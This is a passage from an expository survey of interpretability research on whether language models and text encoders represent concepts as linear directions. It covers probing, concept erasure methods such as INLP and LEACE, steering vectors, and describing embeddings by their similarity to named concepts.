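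Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and language can. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product that puts the directions of such concepts at right angles. The one they use is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the whole vocabulary. It rests on the assumption that, for a word picked at random, the value of one concept says nothing about the value of the other. They prove that C⁻¹v is then the direction that changes a concept without affecting the ones separable from it. In the example, C⁻¹ has rows (8, −4) and (−4, 4), so C⁻¹(1, 1) is (4, 0), which points along (1, 0). The two concept steps have an ordinary cosine of 0.71 and a causal inner product of 0.

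Replacing the dot product is reasonable here because a language model's training doesn't determine the cosines between word vectors. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ, leaves the predictions unchanged but can change those cosines. Text encoders are different because contrastive training works directly on the cosines between texts.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, gender, capitals of countries and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the difference between the two words in a matched pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the gender direction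 did not. After "Long live the", adding enough of the direction for changing gender made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

### Two limits of this account

Most of the 27 directions were also nearly orthogonal to each other under the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues take as support for choosing it. But random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, with cosines typically about 0.02 or less in size. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) object that this geometry appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by C⁻¹ can itself make random vectors nearly orthogonal.

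The same objection applies to an extension of the theory. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) define vectors for concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimate them for more than 900 concepts. They found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly at right angles to "animal", but that the step from a random vector r to "mammal" is not nearly at right angles to r. However, "mammal" is nearly at right angles to r anyway, so the dot product of (mammal − r) with r is about −‖r‖². Lee and colleagues point out that the contrast therefore shows little more than that r is not zero.

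The objection doesn't apply to the other results. Differences between random words don't share a direction, and adding a random vector wouldn't reliably turn kings into queens. The verb concepts also overlap with one another instead of being at right angles, as do the language pairs, and chance wouldn't produce this overlap.

A more serious limit is that the proofs cover only the last layer, where the model combines λ with the word vectors. Park and colleagues say they don't address earlier layers. Yet Lee and colleagues report that linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle of a network, for example at layer 15 of 28 in a study of traits such as truthfulness and flattery. Nobody has yet explained why the middle layers work best. The proofs also don't cover text encoders, because encoders don't predict a next word.

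The theory also shares the limits of the matched pairs it relies on. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) notes that no pair of single words expresses truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts.

### The Othello model

OthelloGPT, a small eight-layer network trained on the board game Othello, at first looked like a counterexample to the strong form. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs and flip any opposing discs they enclose. The network learned only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), non-linear probes could read the board state from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

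Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a different result by relabelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives accuracy in percent. A baseline that always predicts the most common state for a given square and turn scores 61.8.

| Probe | Worst layer | Best layer |
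|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To read a disc's colour, a probe must therefore combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do.

Adding the new directions to the activations also changed which moves the network predicted. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc this way, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. However, the board representation doesn't fully explain the predictions, because late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the full board.

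In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar features of the board. This supports the view that such networks represent the board, but it doesn't specifically support the view that they do so with directions.

### Days on a circle and numbers on a helix

Relabelling doesn't remove every counterexample. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping the features of sparse autoencoders. They found the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. If Monday is day 0, day n lies at about

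(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

A feature is called irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

To test whether models use the circles of days and months, researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 problems with days and 143 of 144 with months. The researchers then moved the day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems with days, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

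A straight line can still separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe for "Monday" would work. But the days do not each have a separate direction that can be added at will. On a perfect circle, adding Monday's vector, (1, 0), to Wednesday's, (−0.22, 0.97), gives (0.78, 0.97), which points exactly towards Tuesday. Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. Their evidence counts against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

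They also suggested that the circle represents continuous time, because "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and found seven separate states instead. When they moved an activation in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Naming an hour shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size outside the plane of the circle, towards "early" or "late", changed it by one to two hours.

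The days form a circle, but the hour varies mostly along its own direction. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. They also cite work showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles. A single direction could represent the line, which can order numbers by size, but not the circles, which can group numbers that differ by a fixed amount, such as those with the same last digit. The paper's interventions suggest that the models add a and b by combining their positions on the helix into the position for a + b.

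These results refute the strong form, but a modified version, in which every feature occupies its own flat subspace of a few dimensions, may still be true. Engels and colleagues propose this version but call the evidence preliminary, partly because they found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret.

### Relations that become linear with frequency

How often a model sees a fact in training seems to affect whether it represents the fact linearly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for one linear map that takes the activation for the subject, such as "France", in a middle layer to the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the object, "Paris":

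o ≈ Ws + b

The linear map o ≈ Ws + b takes a subject's activation s to a representation o of the related object. W and b were estimated from eight examples, using the rate at which o changes with s. This is a broader kind of linearity than a concept direction, since W can move each subject differently. The map can also be used to edit a subject's activation, for example to make the model output that Miles Davis played the guitar. The causality score is the share of these edits that work.

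In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, the score correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in that text. The average score was above 0.9 for relations whose terms appeared together at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held at every stage of training tested, so a relation with enough examples became linear early on.

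Rare relations can stay non-linear even when the model knows them. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but the causality score was 44 percent. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. Nobody varied the frequencies experimentally, so something else about common relations could make them more linear, but a linear method seems more likely to fail on a rare subject than on a common one.

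### Naming the model, layer, feature and data

None of these counterexamples refutes the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that they didn't mean to include features like the days of the week. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone making a claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The feature is linearly represented in that setting if some linear map has an average error over the data below a tolerance fixed in advance. Anyone who claims that the model uses the feature must also predict how the output changes when the vector does.

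A claim that a model represents a concept linearly can be false. With a tolerance of 5 percent errors on random legal games, OthelloGPT's fifth layer linearly represents "mine" and "yours" but not black and white. Researchers may redefine a feature after such a claim fails, as Nanda and colleagues did, but the new definition then has to pass its own tests.

The weak claim that some features are directions becomes true after one success, and no later failure can make it false. Narrower claims that replace it can be tested, but a success with one feature in one model implies little about whether a linear method will work for a new concept, which is what people applying the method need to know. A claim about a fixed list would be more useful, for example that linear probes can read 90 percent of 100 concepts chosen beforehand. Park and colleagues' work on 27 concepts comes close to such a test.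 Merullo and colleagues' thresholds go further because they can be used to predict which relations will be linear before those relations are tested.

Anyone claiming that concepts are single directions also has to specify which changes to the space don't matter. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, a linear probe can be adjusted to work after any invertible linear map, but a statement that two concepts are at right angles holds only if the map preserves angles.

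Sorting the results by these four parts also shows how few of them concern text embeddings:

| Model | Vectors | Feature | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OthelloGPT | activations, every layer | mine or yours | random legal games | a direction |
| LLaMA-2 7B | output word vectors, last-layer activations | 27 contrasts | matched words, short contexts | a direction for 26 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | activations, several layers | days and months | calendar problems | a circle |
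| OLMo, GPT-J | activations, middle to last layer | 25 relations | factual prompts | a linear map if terms co-occur often |
| EmbeddingGemma and two other encoders | text embeddings | who did what | sentences from one template | mostly linear |

The last row is Zhang and McCoy's study of roles and fillers. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2025 test of embeddings in which Guo and colleagues found that attributes such as gender, age and occupation fit a linear pattern better than the same attributes did when shuffled. Lee and colleagues warn that such a test can rule out only the alternative it assumes, in this case that the attributes and the vectors are unrelated.

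One common argument that concepts are represented as directions is also weaker for text embeddings. Elhage and colleagues reason that a network benefits from storing features as directions because the next layer can then pick one out in a single step, but a finished embedding has no next layer. Search software does compare embeddings with dot products, which are linear in each vector, but it uses the whole vector and doesn't need to pick out a single concept.

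## Removing or adding a direction to test whether the model uses it

A vector can represent a concept that has no effect on anything computed from the vector. Suppose a program marks an email as urgent when the first coordinate of its embedding is above 1, and angry emails have a high second coordinate. A probe would detect anger reliably, but the program uses only the first coordinate. To test whether the program uses anger, one has to remove it from the embeddings and see whether the program marks different emails as urgent. With activations, the same test shows whether the later layers of the model use a concept.

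When software compares embeddings by dot product, a direction contributes the product of the two texts' scores on it. The match report and the interview from earlier have a dot product of 8 and score 2.8 and 2.0 on the sports direction, so that direction contributes 2.8×2.0 = 5.6, and removing it from both embeddings leaves 2.4. Their cosine similarity, however, rises from 0.89 to nearly 1, because the remaining vectors point almost the same way.

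### Projecting out a direction

Erasure means changing vectors so that a concept can no longer be predicted from them. The simplest method subtracts each vector's projection onto one direction u of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The result depends on the choice of u. In the earlier two-coordinate example, sports texts scatter around (1, 0) and other texts around (−1, 0), and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The best classifier's weights point along (1, −0.8), while the difference of means points along (1, 0).

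Projecting out the classifier's direction removes only part of the difference between the groups. The direction is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length 1, and the mean difference of (2, 0) has a component of 1.56 along it. Subtracting that component leaves a mean difference of about (0.78, 0.98), and a new classifier trained on the altered vectors would be right 68 percent of the time. Projecting out (1, 0) instead removes the whole mean difference. Only the second coordinate remains, and it has the same distribution in both groups, so a new classifier can do no better than guessing.

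### Iterative projection, mean projection and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, deals with the leftover difference by repeating the procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project out every direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until no classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

In the two-coordinate example, the second round removes the only remaining direction and puts every text at the same point, which erases all other information along with the concept. Real embeddings have more dimensions, but each round can still remove information unrelated to the concept.

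Mean projection finds and removes directions without training a classifier. For each class, it subtracts the average vector of all the others from the average vector of that class, then projects the resulting directions out of the embeddings. A yes-or-no concept such as sports has only one such direction, the difference between the two class means.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction if and only if the class means differ. This holds for any loss that is convex in the classifier's output, such as the log loss of logistic regression. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every text sat at the mean of its class. If the class means were all the same, the classifier would then receive the same input for every text, so it could do no better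 than a constant prediction.

Many transformations make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear map plus a constant that does so with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, P picks out the part of the rescaled space that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept with mean difference d, the formula simplifies to

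r(h) = h − d [w · (h − μ)] / (w · d), where w = Σ⁻¹d

and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors. The weights w point the same way as those of the best linear classifier for normally distributed groups. LEACE therefore reads the concept with the classifier's weights and subtracts it along the difference of means, using what Haufe and colleagues call the filter for the first step and the pattern for the second.

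In the two-coordinate example, LEACE moves a text at (x, y) to (0.8y, y). A text at (2, 1) goes to (0.8, 1), whereas mean projection sends it to (0, 1). Both methods make the group means equal, but the average squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection. LEACE changes less because it keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts. This advantage disappears if the coordinates have mean 0, equal variance and no correlation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting the concept direction is the same as LEACE in that case.

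### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used erasure to test which properties the language model BERT relies on. They took the activations just before the model's word-prediction layer, removed one property with INLP, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results, with accuracies in percent. Before any removal, BERT was right 94 percent of the time, a high rate because the input contained the word it had to predict.

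| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (such as person) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
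| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases far more accurately than guessing, but removing either property slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't show that a model uses a property.

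The result for phrase boundaries supports that conclusion well, but the correlation adds little, because six properties are only enough to detect a very strong relationship. The damage also increases in the same order as the number of directions removed, so part of the difference between properties may reflect how many directions INLP removed. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors leaves very little, whichever directions they are.

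As another control, Elazar and colleagues checked whether INLP had removed anything besides the property. They added the true label back as extra coordinates and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy rose to between 93 and 97 percent for five of the properties, but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other useful information there too.

### Repeating the test with smaller changes

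Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with all three erasure methods. INLP removed 240 to 779 directions, while mean projection and LEACE removed 12 to 45, one per class. Each cell shows word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

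| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions harmed prediction more than removing grammatical relations or the 45 tags, so these two tests provide no evidence that BERT uses either property. The control was unlikely to be informative, because 779 random directions span all 768 dimensions and removing them leaves nothing to predict from.

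With the other two methods, removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the larger drops must come from the particular directions removed. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points in 2020 and by only 7 with LEACE. The smaller changes still made the properties about as hard for a probe to identify. After LEACE, for example, a probe identified grammatical relations correctly 14 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for always guessing the most common one.

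Two further results indicate that INLP also alters unrelated information. Adding back the true grammatical relation raised accuracy to about 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87 percent after INLP. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the 12 tags and looked at each type of word separately, all three methods lowered accuracy most on determiners, conjunctions and pronouns, which depend heavily on grammar. INLP also cut accuracy on nouns by 16 points and on verbs by 10, while LEACE lowered neither.

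The layer where a model appears to use a property can depend on the removal method. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Removal with INLP reduced performance most at layer 6. Removal with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and reduced performance most at layer 11, although part of speech is easiest to probe in earlier layers.

They also removed part of speech from every layer of larger language models, fitting LEACE to each layer after altering the ones before it. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, which would have made part of speech look far more important. LEACE probably also damaged more than the largest Pythia model's use of part of speech, since it raised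 the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, and predicting from word frequencies alone gives 2.66.

### When removal has no effect

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested whether you can conclude that a model doesn't use a property if removing it does no damage. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single noun phrase. The answer depends on two known features, which are how the two nouns are related and whether the context reverses the inference. For example, "I have a poodle" implies "I have a dog", but "I don't have a poodle" doesn't imply "I don't have a dog", because the negation reverses the inference.

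Probes could read both features from the final vector of a RoBERTa model with 80 percent accuracy on its task. INLP made the features much harder to read, yet removing both changed the model's accuracy by only 0.3 points. Removing the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to INLP removing only a few of the vector's many dimensions. It's also possible that the classifier on top of the vector, which isn't purely linear, reads the features in a way that linear probes can't detect.

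Removing the answer lowered a second RoBERTa model's accuracy by 16.5 points, so the test doesn't always fail. As an alternative, Rozanova and colleagues suggest keeping only the directions that the probes found. If accuracy recovers quickly as more of these directions are restored, they contain what the model needs.

Some directions seem to be irrelevant to what the model does. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports on directions for capitulation, meaning a language model changing its answer. In one model, the direction's probe score of 0.632 was statistically significant, but removing the direction had no effect on behaviour. Removing a direction with a score of 0.710 in another model also had no effect. In a third model, where the score was 0.778, removing the direction reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Better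 probes may therefore be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour, but three models are too few to establish a threshold score.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A concept can still be easy to recover after its direction has been removed. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues removed a gender direction from word vectors, so that words such as "nurse" were no longer closer to "she" or "he" along it. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg found that words with the same stereotype were still close to one another, so a word's original bias could be recovered from its neighbours. Stereotyped words apparently share more than their position along the gender direction.

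LEACE would equalize the means of any two labeled groups of words, but its guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example of questions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and statements at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups already have a mean of (0, 0). LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged, and a non-linear classifier could still separate the groups perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without ruining the vectors.

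The guarantee also concerns only the average loss, but a score can be used in other ways, such as ranking texts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank texts informatively when the group means are equal. Suppose that on one coordinate all the non-sports texts are at 0, while 90 percent of the sports texts are at 1 and the rest are at −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression would learn nothing from this coordinate. Yet a random sports text scores higher than a random non-sports text 90 percent of the time.

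A third limit appears when someone trains a new classifier on the altered vectors for a different task. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly, combined over all professions.

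| | Accuracy on professions (%) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier retrained | 78.1 | 0.158 |

Retraining brought back most of the gap, even though no linear classifier could tell women from men better than by guessing.

Equal means overall don't guarantee equal means within each profession, which could explain this. Suppose 80 percent of the women are nurses and 20 percent are surgeons, and the reverse is true of the men. On one coordinate, female nurses are at 0.4, male nurses at 1.6, female surgeons at −1.6 and male surgeons at −0.4. Women and men both average 0, so the coordinate passes the LEACE test. But women and men in the same profession are 1.2 apart, and a classifier that uses this coordinate to recognize nurses will treat them differently.

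Linear erasure therefore removes linear information about the labelled concept on data like those used to fit it. This is enough to show that a linear classifier isn't relying on an overall difference between groups, but not that the embedding is free of gender information.

### Steering

Instead of removing a concept, one can add more of it. Steering changes an activation h at a chosen layer to

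h′ = h + αs

where s is a concept direction, called the steering vector, and α sets the strength. The later layers then continue from h′. If the output expresses the concept more strongly, the direction has an effect on the model, which no probe can show.

Adding a direction often has an unreliable effect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model, with 36 sets of questions, each about a trait such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. For each trait, Braun ran the model on 250 questions, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activations at layer 13. Braun then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions and measured how much the score of the answer showing the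 trait changed relative to the opposite answer.

On average, the vectors had the intended effect, but they had the opposite effect on about a third of the individual questions. For single traits, that share ranged from 3 to 50 percent.

Two geometric measures predicted which traits would be easy to steer. One is how well the individual differences agree with their average, measured by cosine similarity. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), for example, have an average of (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. The other is how far apart the activations with and without the trait lie along the steering vector:

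d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((v⁺ + v⁻)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the two groups' mean projections onto the vector, and v⁺ and v⁻ are the variances of those projections. In the two-coordinate sports example, d′ is 2 along the difference of means and 3.3 along the classifier's direction. Traits with better agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Braun tried seven types of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem. Some of the resulting vectors were nearly at right angles to each other (cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86), yet most prompt types succeeded and failed on much the same traits. He concludes that some traits don't correspond well to any single direction. The evidence fits this conclusion, but all of it comes from one model choosing between two answers.

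For the traits that were hardest to steer, the two groups overlapped heavily along the steering vector, yet linear classifiers separated them. These traits seem easy to detect but hard to change, although some of the separation was inevitable because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit the classifiers, and each activation had 4,096 coordinates.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives stronger evidence of the same gap. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, but steering the model towards particular next words had no effect in the early layers. The logit lens, which needs no training, was a better predictor of where steering works. It applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier activation and checks whether the correct next word ranks first. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers and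 five models, its highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

Concepts that score zero on both measures account for part of that correlation. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others. The logit lens can also miss other obstacles to steering. It detected gender well, but steering towards "she" had little effect because the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4.

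The layer where steering works depends on the concept. Researchers usually steer at a middle layer, and Billa found a usable direction for refusing requests there. But adding a direction for "Paris" at Gemma's middle layer had no effect on prompts about London. Adding it at layer 22 of 26 led the model to continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

### Why the best direction for reading may be a poor one for steering

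In the two-coordinate example, the classifier's direction (1, −0.8) is better than (1, 0) for detecting sports. But adding it to a vector also lowers the second coordinate, which doesn't change when a text becomes more about sports. A step of length 1 in the classifier's direction moves the vector only 0.78 along (1, 0), and the rest of the step may have effects unrelated to sports.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a series of directions

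v(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within a group and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this gives the best classifier's direction if Σ has an inverse, and as λ grows it approaches the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, it passes from (1, −0.8) through (1, −0.4) at λ = 1 towards (1, 0).

A stronger push nearly always has more effect, so the strength was adjusted for each direction until all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, reading worked best with λ near the average variance per coordinate, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means.

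For truthfulness, the direction that read the concept best had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for reading and steering. The separation between reading and steering directions was more stable, appearing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Park and colleagues' causal inner product doesn't resolve this difference, because it applies to the last layer and the main experiments used layers a little before the middle.

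A direction may also fail because later layers barely respond to it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the term "dead weight" for directions that a probe weights heavily although changing them hardly affects the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break down the effect of a small step v on the probability of words that express a concept:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

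J describes how the model's word scores respond to a small change in the activation, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each word by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the step changes the output. In four language models, most of this sensitivity lay in about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1 percent of the dimensions. The second factor, responsiveness, or σ(r), depends on how likely the concept's words already are. It is 0.4 when their total probability is 0.2, and 0.03 when their total probability is 0.001. The third factor, alignment, is whether the step favours the concept's words or other words.

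With 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent, while low alignment could make the concept less likely. All three factors vary with the context. In most models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, so no fixed steering vector can be ideal in every context. This may be one reason steering moved so many of Braun's questions the wrong way.

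Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. The typical accuracy of these probes was 90.4 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for ordinary probes, but they steered 17 to 118 percent better, depending on the model. Much of the information an ordinary probe uses therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the output. However, the restricted probes often steered only about as well as the difference of means, which is much easier to compute.

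## Describing a text embedding by its similarity to named concepts

Probes and concept directions start from a property that a researcher has already chosen. To describe an unfamiliar text embedding, the researcher can instead embed a long list of concept names, such as "Sports" and "Taxation", with the same encoder and measure how close the text's embedding is to each name's embedding.

### Similarities as coordinates

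Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, call this method CES, short for Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces. If l is the embedding of a text and ĉ₁ to ĉₙ are the embeddings of n concept names, the new description is

CES(l) = (sim(l, ĉ₁), …, sim(l, ĉₙ))

where sim is usually cosine similarity. The method needs no training and uses only the encoder's outputs. If all the embeddings have length 1, the cosines are dot products and the formula becomes a matrix multiplication, CES(l) = Ml, where each row of M is the embedding of one concept name.

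For example, suppose an encoder places "Sports" at (2, −1, 2), "People" at (0, 3, 4) and "Taxation" at (−2, 1, 2). The match report at (2, 1, 2), the interview at (1, 2, 2) and the tax form at (−2, 2, 1) then have these cosine similarities:

| | Sports | People | Taxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Interview | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Tax form | −0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

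The top concept for each text is sensible, but "People" scores at least 0.67 for all three, so a high score may only mean that a concept's name is close to most texts. Subtracting each concept's average score over many texts could correct for this. The corrected scores show how much closer a name is to a text than usual, rather than how close it is. In the example, the correction changes the interview's top concept from "People" to "Sports" (0.19 against 0.16).

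### Choosing the concepts

Simhi and Markovitch took their concepts from Wikipedia's categories, which form a hierarchy. A category's level is the smallest number of steps from the top of the hierarchy. The table shows the concepts closest to the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", as measured with a sentence encoder based on the language model RoBERTa.

| Concept list | Number of concepts | Three closest concepts |
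|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 37 | Mass media; People; Health |
| Level 2 | 706 | Organizations associated with the COVID-19 pandemic; Global health; Health disasters |
| Level 3 | 3,467 | Viruses; Infectious diseases; Disease outbreaks |
| Refined for the article | 768 | Viruses; Disease outbreaks; Virus taxonomy |

Level 1 is too coarse to be useful here, but the lists grow quickly at deeper levels, and most of the detail is irrelevant to any one subject. The refined list in the last row adds detail only where the texts need it. The algorithm works as follows:

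1. Start with the 37 categories of level 1.
2. Compute the concept scores of some sample texts, here the first ten sentences of the news article, and average them.
3. Take the category with the highest average and add the best of its subcategories to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list reaches the desired size.

In step 3, the best subcategories are those that share most of their parent categories with their siblings, which suggests that they really are kinds of the category above.

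Choosing the concept with the highest average similarity favours names that are close to every text. In the three-text example, the algorithm would expand "People", which distinguishes the texts least. When the texts have class labels, Simhi and Markovitch also favour expanding a concept that is the top one for texts of different classes. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) uses variance instead, adding a subcategory if its similarity varies more from text to text than its parent's does. In the example, the variance is 0.27 for "Sports" and 0.01 for "People". This criterion also produced some odd choices, including "Kite festivals" and "Potato museums".

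### Arbitrary names and the rater test

Simhi and Markovitch first tested whether the concept scores preserve the information in the embeddings. They trained one classifier on the original embeddings and another on the scores for 768 concepts, then measured how often their predictions matched. Agreement is a stricter measure than accuracy, because two classifiers can each be 80 percent accurate and still agree on only 60 percent of the texts.

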